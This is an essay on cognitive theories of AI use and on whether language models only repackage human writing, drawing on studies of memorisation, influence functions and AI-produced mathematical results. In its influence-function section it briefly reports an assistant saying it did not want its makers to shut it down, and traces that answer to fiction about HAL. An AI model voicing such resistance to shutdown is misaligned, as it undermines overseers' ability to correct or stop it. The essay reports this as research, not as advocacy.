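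System 0 has the opposite difficulty, which is to explain why AI's influence should worry Ilse if AI is already part of her mind. Ganapini and colleagues reply that System 1 also produces biases that Ilse would reject on reflection, yet it still belongs to her. They say the difference is that System 1 is native to her brain, whereas AI joined later and can bring in aims she never chose. This reply is slightly awkward for anyone who relies on the extended mind thesis, because it gives weight to being inside the skull, which Clark and Chalmers argued should not matter.

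### Intentions that form during the work

Both numbered theories fit best where the user already knows what she wants, such as a restaurant or an answer. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, whose account of "midtended" cognition develops an idea from an earlier paper by Barandiaran and Almendros, focus on cases where she has not fully worked that out. They imagine someone at a conference who says that the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring, but that his writing is "too...", and cannot find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", which the speaker uses to finish the sentence. The opinion was the speaker's own, but the colleague supplied the word for it, as a language model could.

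On a traditional philosophical account, a person acts intentionally when a desire, and a belief about how to satisfy it, cause her to act, so the intention comes before the action. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think a lot of creative work works differently. A writer puts down a sentence, reads it, sees that it is not quite what she meant, and only then finds out what she did mean. She is working in two loops, one of writing and one of editing, and a model can now take part in either. They call it midtention when the model's contributions become part of how she intentionally produces the work, while she keeps some sense of being its author. They compare her to a potter whose clay starts to shape itself in anticipation of her hands.

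Midtention covers fewer uses of language models than it seems to. If Ilse asks for a whole application letter and then edits it, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would class the exchange as conversation, because complete pieces of text pass back and forth. Her letter becomes a case of midtention if the software offers words while she types, and each word she accepts affects what she writes next. They use the term depth for how finely the exchange is divided, from whole texts to single words. Another dimension, width, is how much the model takes into account, from the last word typed to everything she has ever written and read. A model that has seen her old letters is more likely to offer the word she was looking for.

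The weak point in the definition is the sense of authorship. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion because they were about to write it anyway, or out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. Ilse might feel equally like the author in each case, so we cannot judge from that feeling how much of the letter she intended.

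A user who claims authorship of a text does not necessarily feel that she wrote it. Ganapini and colleagues cite a study of the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people did not feel that they owned text an AI had written but still presented themselves as its authors. They count this as evidence that users absorb the model's output into themselves, but it looks more like evidence against that. Someone who claims a text without feeling that it is hers has not absorbed it, and by Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's definition she is not midtending either.

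Ilse may also keep using a word she accepted for her letter after she has sent it. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, argue that users take on a model's ways of using language, much as people take on each other's. In their example, a woman likes the phrase a colleague always uses to end meetings. When she first borrows it, she feels that she is acting like the colleague. They call this incarnating. Later the phrase becomes one of the things she says, and she has incorporated it. If Ilse reads enough chatbot prose, she may start to open her own letters the way a chatbot does.

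None of this requires the model to have a mind. People also pick up language from scriptures that never had one identifiable author. Cuffari and colleagues hold that a language model has no purposes of its own and does not maintain its own existence, and they describe it as a "library-that-talks". But they refuse to call it just another tool, because people talk to it with habits they developed for talking to one another. In a human conversation, both parties adjust and have something at stake. With a chatbot only Ilse does, so she has to supply all the meaning of the exchange herself, which Cuffari and colleagues call "susceptive sense-making". If she gave the chatbot her old letters to imitate, some of what she takes from it may have been hers already.

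They add that a more agreeable chatbot can mean more work for the user. In one study they cite, when early ChatGPT users said they were about to supply some files, the chatbot produced a long, useless answer before receiving them. The users learned to word their opening messages to prevent this. Newer products may well do this less. The claim about incorporation doesn't depend on this problem, but so far it is supported mostly by argument. A direct test would compare what people write unaided before and after months of using a model.

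### Does "system" name a mechanism?

Julian Jara-Ettinger, a professor of psychology and computer science at Yale, suggested in Communications of the ACM that whether something is part of human cognition could depend on what happens if it is removed. Without System 2, people would have fundamentally different minds. Without notebooks and other things to write on, nobody could have invented rockets. But many people don't use ChatGPT, and he asked whether they are that different from those who do.

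This is a good reason to distrust the grander claims, but the removal test measures how much people depend on something, not whether it is a system in the mind. Notebooks pass the test, yet no psychologist has proposed a separate system for them. The comparison is also uneven, because Jara-Ettinger removes writing from a whole civilisation but removes ChatGPT from only some of the people in one. Someone who has never used a chatbot also differs from someone who loses one after relying on it for years. And System 0 includes search engines, maps and recommendation feeds, so most people who avoid ChatGPT still have a System 0.

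Riva (2025) proposes a better version of the test in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*. People would first get used to AI that filters, ranks and summarises for them in the background. Researchers would then change or withdraw the AI and record how people's performance, attention and strategies change. Riva thinks this would distinguish superficial tool use from deep integration. But a carpenter also works more slowly without a power saw, and Ganapini and colleagues grant that dependence alone is compatible with ordinary tool use.

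Ganapini and colleagues give more weight to influence that outlasts the tool. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with a biased AI system and kept reproducing its bias after the system was taken away. Ganapini and colleagues say that Shaw and Nave cannot easily predict this, because surrender ends with the consultation. But Shaw and Nave list a route by which repeated exposure to System 3 retrains a person's intuitions. A student may also keep a teacher's bias for years, and we would say that she learned it, not that the teacher became part of her mind.

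Researchers dispute whether even Systems 1 and 2 are mechanisms. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, say that the two systems do not exist. Sherman and Klein (2023) think researchers must test how far any given process has the features of one or the other. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend the distinction, arguing that deliberate reasoning draws heavily on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

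Neither of the new systems has a criterion like that. Shaw and Nave's examples of external cognition include ChatGPT, Google Maps and a dating service's matching algorithm, which work in quite different ways. The numbering is not settled either. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) uses "System 0" for bodily processes that precede thought and "System 3" for collective intelligence.

Shaw and Nave would answer that the word "tool" leaves out what they want to explain: how a person decides, moment to moment, whether to hand a task over, trust the result or override it. Riva responds to the complaint that newspapers, libraries and search engines shaped people's thinking long before AI did. He concedes that the individual features are old but says their combination and scale are new. He says the filtering is also new because it runs continuously and adapts to each user, whereas every reader of a newspaper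 got the same front page.

These are good reasons to study what Shaw, Nave and Riva describe, but they do not show that there is an extra system. Offloading and surrender are things a user does, and we can predict when she will do them without deciding what to call the model. *Position* (2026) finds System 0 a useful way to frame the problem but describes it as a theoretical proposal that still needs direct empirical validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends treating Systems 1 and 2 as an organising metaphor rather than as sharply bounded parts of the mind. Systems 0 and 3 are most useful when read the same way, as names for two points at which a model can lead someone wrong. Ilse, for example, might check every sentence of an answer and still miss a danger it left out.

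## The objection that models repackage human writing

The theories of System 0 and System 3 assume that a language model adds something to a person's thinking. Critics of external intelligence doubt that it adds anything of its own. Developers train a model on text that people wrote, so that it produces more text of the same kind. According to the repackaging objection, the model's answers only rearrange that text, and the intelligence in them belongs to the people who wrote it. If the objection is right, Ilse's chatbot gives her a quick way to draw on the writing of many strangers, but it is not an able colleague.

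The objection can apply even when a model copies nothing. A person can paraphrase other people's ideas without repeating any of their sentences and still have no ideas of her own. So critics can accept that nearly every long answer is new text and still argue that everything of value in it came from human writers.

Earlier critics used blunter comparisons. In 2021 Emily Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of speech with an element of chance. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), Bender's group argued that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so the models' text expresses no intention and rests on no model of the world. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, because the JPEG image format saves space by throwing away detail.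 Ted Underwood, who studies literature with computers, describes the later phrase "cultural technology" as a somewhat more positive response to the same breakthrough.

### How a model writes the letter

In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a more exact account of what the model does with human writing. He leaves out neural networks because he suspects they are just the first method that worked. In his account, developers fit a probability model to text. Given a prompt, the model estimates what comes next by smoothing over similar contexts, and the software samples from that estimate.

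Training adjusts the model's probabilities to match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 90 of every 100 letters that begin "Dear Hiring" continue with "Manager" and the other 10 with "Committee". If the model gives "Manager" a probability of 0.9, its average training penalty on that word is about 0.33. Any other probability gives a higher penalty, such as 0.47 at 0.99 and 0.69 at 0.5. A model that minimises the penalty therefore imitates how people write.

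In statistics, conditioning means asking how likely one thing is given another. Ilse's prompt contains her degree, her work history and the job advertisement, so the relevant probabilities are those for text that follows a request like hers, which differ from those for letters in general.

Nobody has ever written a request exactly like hers, though, so a model that only counted would have nothing to count. It needs smoothing, which means borrowing from contexts that it treats as similar. Shalizi identifies attention, a central component of current models, with a statistical method called kernel smoothing. In a simple version, each earlier case i gets a score sᵢ for how similar it is to the present one:

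P(next word | context) = Σ sᵢyᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if case i continued with the word in question and 0 otherwise. If three earlier letters have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the closest and the most distant continued with "Committee", that word gets a probability of 0.7. The formula shows how a model can respond sensibly to a new prompt, although a real model does not keep a list of old letters. Smoothing also determines which details the model loses, which is part of why Shalizi calls these models lossy. If Ilse takes an unusual form of a common medicine, the model may answer as if she took the usual one.

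The model then picks a word at random according to the probabilities and repeats the process. Shalizi notes that most people have little experience with devices that sample from such complicated distributions, and thinks role-playing games may be the nearest thing. He concludes that a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and lacks even the sort of goal a thermostat has. He thinks worrying that one will become an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library card catalogue running wild.

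Shalizi's description of pretraining as smoothing is hard to fault, but it fits both a model that only matches words and one that learns which cases should be treated alike. Two equations with different numbers look different but need the same method, while two questions about medicines can differ by one word and need opposite answers. A model that treats the right cases as similar has done much of what a teacher would ask of a student, whereas one that matches words has done very little. How much human writers contributed to an answer depends on what sort of similarity the model has learned, which researchers can investigate.

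The account also fits later training less well. Shalizi grants in a footnote that developers can aim for a distribution other than that of the training text, and that training on human ratings does this to some extent. In reinforcement learning with an automatic check, people design the check but do not write the attempts the model learns from.

### Catalogues and prices

Shalizi also co-wrote the 2025 article on cultural technologies with Farrell and two others. They think a model finds things, as a catalogue does, but also reorganises them, as a market does. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price sums up economic relations too complex for anyone to follow. A baker who sees that flour costs more can use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a strike. Prices also leave things out, such as the harm from carbon emissions. Farrell and colleagues think a model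 similarly condenses written culture, which is too large for anyone to read, into a form that people can use.

The price comes from buyers and sellers, and the conventions in Ilse's letter come from earlier applicants. Shalizi gives a similar example from programming. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pattern to clean up messy data is dealing indirectly with the people who used to answer such questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other.

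In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call such summaries coarse-grainings, which keep some features of a thing and drop the rest. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat to raise its grade, and farmers felt robbed by a system they found hard to dispute. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to create winners and losers in the same way. The losers may include people with rare cases, where models are least accurate, and a model's answer may not show that the case is rare. Ilse should therefore trust an answer about two widely used medicines more than one about an unusual pair, even if both sound equally confident.

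The comparison with prices gives the repackaging objection less support than it seems to. A price can reflect a drought, a strike and a change in fashion even if no single trader knows about all three. If a model is like a price, some of what it produces was never in any author's head. Farrell and colleagues accept this, and suggest using models to look for patterns in human culture "invisible to any particular human", but they deny that a model is an intelligent agent. Someone could agree with them and still think a model can tell Ilse something no author knew.

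### Intellect and intelligence

Shalizi draws on *The House of Intellect*, a 1959 book by the historian Jacques Barzun, to explain what models do provide. Barzun distinguished intelligence, which is live and private, from intellect, which is "intelligence stored up" and shared. A person's intelligence dies with her unless she puts it into some lasting form. Intellect consists of the signs, conventions and chains of reasoning that a community hands down. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which took many acts of intelligence to create. Millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it, while some intelligent people, such as Charlemagne, never learned it.

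Shalizi says that large models have learned nearly all the formulas and templates of written culture. He does not mean this as an insult to the models or the culture. Scientific papers in a field, for example, follow much the same plan, so a reader can quickly find which chemicals the researchers used. He concludes that models will not put "creative intelligence on tap, but rather stored and accumulated intellect". Microsoft's heading "You can buy intelligence on tap" makes the claim he rejects. Yet he thinks access to intellect can make people smarter, as markets and scientific disciplines do.

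Shalizi went further in a talk the next year, *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi 2026), which describes generative AI as mechanised tradition. In the text of the talk, which the economist Brad DeLong republished with comments (DeLong 2026), Shalizi grants that a model produces things it could never have memorised. He worries that it has only the outward forms of a tradition, without the inner structure or the human significance. People take in a tradition by practising it, and an apprentice may start by washing bottles or stretching canvases, whereas a model gets only the written results. Shalizi says that this might sometimes be fine and might sometimes be a shambles.

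DeLong's own comments complicate the neat division. He says the hardest problem is often choosing which earlier thinker or tradition to follow, and that models have an advantage at this. A reader with a catalogue has to make that choice herself. If Ilse describes her thesis problem and the model suggests a technique from a field she has never studied, the technique is part of intellect in Barzun's sense, but it is less clear whether selecting it for her problem is too. Barzun counted the channels that bring the right piece of knowledge to a problem as part of intellect, but he was thinking of channels that people use, and Ilse did not know what to look for.

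Developmental psychologists draw a similar distinction between imitation and innovation. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares models with children and also classes models as cultural technologies. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu says that models can summarise conventional wisdom but cannot "expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve" on it as a young human can. The 2023 paper's subtitle ends with a cautious "(yet)?". Systems built on language models have since found mathematical results that nobody had written down, so the claim that AI cannot expand what people know is no longer plausible, though these results do not settle the rest of Yiu's list.

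Farrell and colleagues add that without innovation there would be nothing worth imitating. That is true of a culture as a whole, but it does not show that an imitator can never innovate, since every human innovator began by imitating someone.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Some of the dispute is factual, and the simplest fact to check is how much human writing a model can repeat word for word. Researchers say a model has memorised a passage when it has stored the training text closely enough to reproduce it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured memorisation in models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers went through each book step by step, calculating how likely a model was to continue a passage exactly as the book does.

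A high probability of reproducing a passage is very unlikely to be due to luck. If a model gave each correct token a probability of one half, it would reproduce a 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 99 per cent per token, it would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. For some books, Llama 3 and later models from Meta had memorised about ten times as much as the researchers had estimated for the worst case. The heavily memorised books included out-of-copyright works by Joyce and Fitzgerald and popular works by Rowling and Tolkien that are still in copyright.

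The researchers stress that most of their experiments measured only whether a model could continue many separate passages, not whether it could recite a book from start to finish. But the amount of text extracted this way was large enough that they tried to reconstruct a book from a single opening prompt, something they say they would not have believed possible before.

Companies train their commercial models not to output copyrighted text, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long stretches of copyrighted books from four such models. The paper counts only long, unbroken and nearly word-for-word passages, so that chance matches would not inflate the total. The training had made the text harder to extract but had not removed it from the weights.

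The models can reproduce these books more exactly than the comparison with a blurry JPEG suggests. This also refutes the claim that a model learns only general patterns. But the researchers chose books they had reason to think a model had memorised and then set out to extract them, so their results do not measure how often a model copies when someone like Ilse asks an ordinary question.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

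To find out how much one document matters to an answer, researchers could remove the document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result from a model that already exists. The influence of a document z on an answer is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In this formula, θ is all the model's weights, and L(z, θ) is the training penalty on the document z. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the penalty would grow if each weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so the formula has a minus sign. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average penalty over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying the document's gradient by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how far the weights would move. The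 function f is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the answer, and ∇f shows how f would change as the weights moved.

A positive influence means that learning more from the document would make the answer more likely. Adding another copy of the document multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7 if the influence is 1, and by about 1.1 if it is 0.1.

For a model with billions of weights, H has billions of rows and columns, so nobody can compute it exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation to study models with up to 52 billion weights. They scanned at least 10 million training sequences in most experiments. They first tested the method on famous passages that the model could complete, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The 100 most influential sequences all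 contained nearly identical passages, so the method can detect plain copying.

They found no clear case of memorisation in typical answers from an AI assistant. No answer copied an entire sentence from the training text, or the flow of ideas in an entire paragraph, although they could not rule out subtler memorisation. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and an answer usually depended on a great many sequences, but not equally. In a model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the question. So thousands of authors probably did contribute to Ilse's letter, as Farrell and colleagues say, but some contributed much more than others.

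Grosse and colleagues also looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant said it did not want its makers to shut it down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared a few words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject; one was about bishops in the American colonies. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top text was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010* in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. In this case, the larger model's smoothing had connected texts by theme, even though their wording was quite different.

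Other results favour the critics, because they suggest that in some cases a model learns something more like a sequence of words than a fact about the world. Grosse and colleagues invented a country called Astrobia, with a first president named Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much various made-up sentences would help a model complete a statement about who held the office. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and what remained came from the name alone. Anyone who understood the sentence would know the fact in either order. The same thing happened with translation, where English text followed by Mandarin had at least ten times the influence of the same text in the opposite order.

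### Finding the answer or learning the method

A critic could still say that the model had absorbed the answer to each question from its training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as two-step sums or the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

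For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues did find results of individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents, outside the top 500. The model had been trained on those results but apparently did not depend on them.

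The models' reasoning depended on documents that showed a method. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope, in formulas or computer code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. When the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, this pattern mostly disappeared.

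This refutes the version of the objection in which the model looks up a stored answer, at least for these problems. Yet the methods came from people. Pages from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, appeared among the most influential documents ten times as often as their share of the training text would predict. That is very close to what Shalizi said about the data-cleaning request, and Barzun listed chains of reasoning among the contents of intellect. So critics can make a stronger argument, that people supply the methods and the model only applies them. But we give a pupil credit for correctly applying a known method to numbers nobody has tried, and we don't usually credit her teacher for each sum, so critics would have to explain why the model deserves less credit than the pupil.

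Ruis and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They searched only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they did find were so clearly relevant. They also ignored all training after pretraining. The problems they tested were very easy by current standards, and the result may not carry over to long arguments or to subjects without clear methods.

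Researchers also disagree about how well influence functions work. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. One cause is the error from approximating H. A deeper one is that influence functions estimate changes in a model's weights, which do not always produce matching changes in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had tested their own rankings by removing the most influential documents from the data for a model's later training and training it again. Its accuracy fell by more than when they removed the same number at random. That suggests the rankings contain real information, though the test used much less text than pretraining does.

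Both sides have reason to care whether influence scores are reliable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites Grosse and colleagues for the claim that someone with access to the model and its training text can trace an output back to individual authors. If the scores are unreliable, that person may still be able to show what kinds of writing an answer depends on, but could not divide the credit for Ilse's letter among particular applicants.

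*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) avoids tracing altogether by training models on abstract, structured exercises before any ordinary text. The exercises contained no facts or opinions, but they improved later training on language, code and mathematics. Although people designed the exercises, some of a model's skill with human writing can evidently come from material that is not human writing, and it is hard to attribute that part of the skill to any author.

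### Does it matter where an ability came from?

Even if a model learned everything from human text, critics would still need to show that it is therefore not intelligent. A student may learn nearly all her mathematics from books and teachers, but we still consider the intelligence hers.

Grzankowski and colleagues examine arguments based on how a model acquired its abilities or how it produces its output. They ask whether models have minds, a larger question than whether models solve problems, but much of what they say applies to both. Some critics argue that a model gives good answers because its developers trained it to predict text full of good answers, so there is no need to add that it can reason. This argument works only if training and reasoning are competing explanations and training is the better one.

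Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that text prediction and reasoning are competing explanations of a model's output. Nerve signals explain why Ilse took an umbrella, and so does her belief that it would rain. Likewise, predicting text may require reasoning. A model completing a logical argument may do so by drawing the inference, since that is one way to predict the next word. Their example, the argument that Socrates is mortal, is a poor test because it appears many times in every model's training data, but the point holds for arguments about people no one has heard of.

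Grzankowski and colleagues also doubt that the explanation from training is better, because it applies too easily. "It predicts the next token" is true whether a model gets a sum right or wrong, so it gives Ilse no idea what to expect. "It has learned how to calculate a slope" implies that the model will succeed with new numbers, which she can check. They agree that the argument from origin sometimes works. If a model says that it is in pain, the many descriptions of pain in its training text explain the statement well enough without any pain.

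Other critics say that a model has the wrong kind of history to understand anything. Bender's group, for example, pointed out that a model never shared thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent what readers think and want, especially when people rate its answers during later training. They add that cognitive science is too young a field for anyone to know which histories understanding requires. Two of the four authors, Keeling and Street, work at Google, which sells language models, but readers can judge the reply without taking anything from them on trust.

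Blunter sceptics call a model "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh painting is pigment in oil and also a work of art. A more careful sceptic might add that text prediction explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, she has conceded that the model does those things, and if it doesn't, she has assumed what she set out to prove.

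I'd expect few sceptics to feel trapped by this.

A sceptic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as words appearing on a screen, and then ask what best explains it. This approach doesn't assume an answer, and it makes the dispute depend on how the model responds to unfamiliar problems.

Describing a model's parts doesn't settle the repackaging objection, because a system can do what none of its parts can. A story that Shalizi retells to show how alike a program and a social organisation can be also illustrates this. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. They gave cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one routine or held one piece of memory, and together they proved theorems without anyone in the room having to understand the proof. A defender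 of the objection could answer that the intelligence was Newell and Simon's, since they wrote the rules. That answer is harder to give for a language model, because its rules came from training rather than from an author.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

If origin does not decide the question, a model's performance on changed problems might. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy, saying that he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models kept giving this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died in the crash. They compare this apparent repetition of a familiar text with a mistake people make. Many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, answer two without noticing that it was Noah. A single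 mistake of this sort shows that a system sometimes relies on a pattern, but does not show whether it can do anything else.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa et al. (2025) looked for a more systematic failure. They trained a model on the paths of planets, and it became good at predicting where a planet would go next. It could have done this by learning Newton's laws, or by learning patterns that happen to give the right positions. To find out which, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly adapted the model to small artificial datasets that fitted the laws, and examined how it filled in the cases they had left out. A model that had learned Newton's laws should follow them in those cases. Theirs consistently failed to, and behaved as if it had learned a separate rule of thumb for each task.

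The same research included much simpler worlds. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes one in which a frog jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out each move. A model could work out the layout from the calls alone when there were only a few pads, but it did worse as the researchers made the world more complex.

Shalizi cites this work as a sign that models may have the outward form of a tradition without its inner structure. He also gives a reason to expect such failures in the version of his talk that DeLong republished. He notes that there are many patterns a current model cannot learn exactly, so it learns approximations, which are often shortcuts that work very badly on unfamiliar cases.

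The planetary model is odd evidence for the repackaging objection, because it learned from computed orbits, not human writing. Its failure shows that good predictions do not prove a grasp of the underlying law. This is a problem for anyone who infers intelligence from fluent answers, whatever the model learned from. The failure is weaker evidence about large language models, whose training text includes Newton's laws and thousands of worked examples.

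The failure does not seem inevitable either. *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to Vafa et al., traces it partly to the way the model received the data. Dividing space into tokens can make neighbouring points look unrelated, so the researchers had the model predict positions as continuous numbers instead. They also trained it to cope with noise in its own predictions. They found that built-in preferences of this kind are key to whether a model learns the true laws. A model trained to predict can therefore learn either a law or a collection of shortcuts, and finding out which requires testing it on cases where the two give different answers.

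## Results that were not in any human text

Open problems in mathematics provide such a test, as long as someone first checks that no existing text contains an answer for the model to repeat. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. The repackaging objection was right about that case. Seven months later an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom signed the paper that experts wrote in support of the proof.

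### Many attempts and a way to check them

The simplest way for a model to get past its sources is to try many times, since the same prompt can lead to different attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 1 in 100, a hundred attempts include a success about 63 per cent of the time, and five hundred do so about 99 per cent of the time. Attempts by one model share weaknesses, so the real figures are lower, and if p is zero, no number of attempts will help. The formula also leaves out the task of picking out a right answer. Someone with five hundred answers, five of them right, needs a way to check them that is easier than solving the problem.

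Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check to improve the model. In a simple version, the model makes a batch of attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if its answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then adjusts the weights in proportion to the sum, over all the attempts, of

(r − b) ∇ log P(attempt)

Here r is the attempt's score, b is the average score in the batch, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the attempt more likely. If two of ten attempts pass, b is 0.2, so r − b is 0.8 for each success and −0.2 for each failure. The update therefore favours the successes and makes the failures less likely. If all ten fail, r − b is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

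This formula doesn't refer to human text. Pretraining penalises a model for departing from what people wrote, but here a method that nobody has written down receives the full reward if its answer passes. A critic could point out that such training only strengthens steps the model can already find by luck, but small improvements to those steps multiply. If a proof needs 20 steps and the model finds each with probability 0.5, it will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises that probability to 0.9, it will succeed about once in eight.

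Proofs are much harder to check than numerical answers. A program can compare a number with the correct one, though a model sometimes reaches the correct number by bad reasoning. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an internal model's attempts at ten research problems, notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Proof assistants such as Lean remove much of this difficulty. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step against fixed logical rules, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. But Lean does not check whether the formal theorem is the one people meant to prove. If Ilse formalized the claim that her record arrangement of points exists but forgot to require that the points be different, an arrangement that lists one point a thousand times might pass. People therefore still need to read the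 statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. In one example from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the statement takes nine lines and the paper that proves it takes 199 pages.

### An exponent of exactly 9/4

Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach.

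Researchers spent decades lowering the best known upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, which reached about 2.371 by 2024. François Le Gall, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the numerical gains since 1987 had been small and extremely hard to get. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that researchers had made even less progress on lower bounds. Any method has to produce n² numbers, so ω is at least 2. The best lower bounds, such as 2.5n², added only a constant factor, which doesn't change the exponent. Many researchers expected ω to be 2.

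OpenAI's model settled the question in two months. In early October the company released a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The method draws on a theory Strassen developed for tensors, the arrays of numbers mathematicians use to describe such calculations. On 24 November a second paper proved that no method can do better. It shows that for grids with 10,000 rows and columns, every method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, or five for each number in the result. This minimum per number rises as the grids grow.

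The second proof works by contradiction. The paper shows that if some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually fall below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such algorithm can exist.

People posed the problem and built the theory behind the October method. After the method's release, according to Maier, Rafael Pass gave an independent proof of it and others extended it. Shpilka (2026) wrote the method out as an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. For the lower bound, OpenAI supplied a formal proof in Lean. That proof leaves out division, which the paper allows, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent for infinite number systems.

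This result is hard to see as an average of what people had written, because a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have given ω as 2. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of that value. He doubted it, but he never expected proving any lower bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous conjecture in his field.

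### Quantum computers and random inputs

Quantum computers can factor large numbers far faster than any known ordinary method because the problem has a hidden repeating pattern. Random inputs almost never contain such patterns. In the late 2000s Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proved that, if a certain conjecture about polynomials is true, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer.

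Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up, explains the conjecture with a dial wired to a row of switches. Each switch is one bit of the input, and the dial shows the quantum computer's probability of answering yes. A polynomial gives the reading, and PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) uses this one:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

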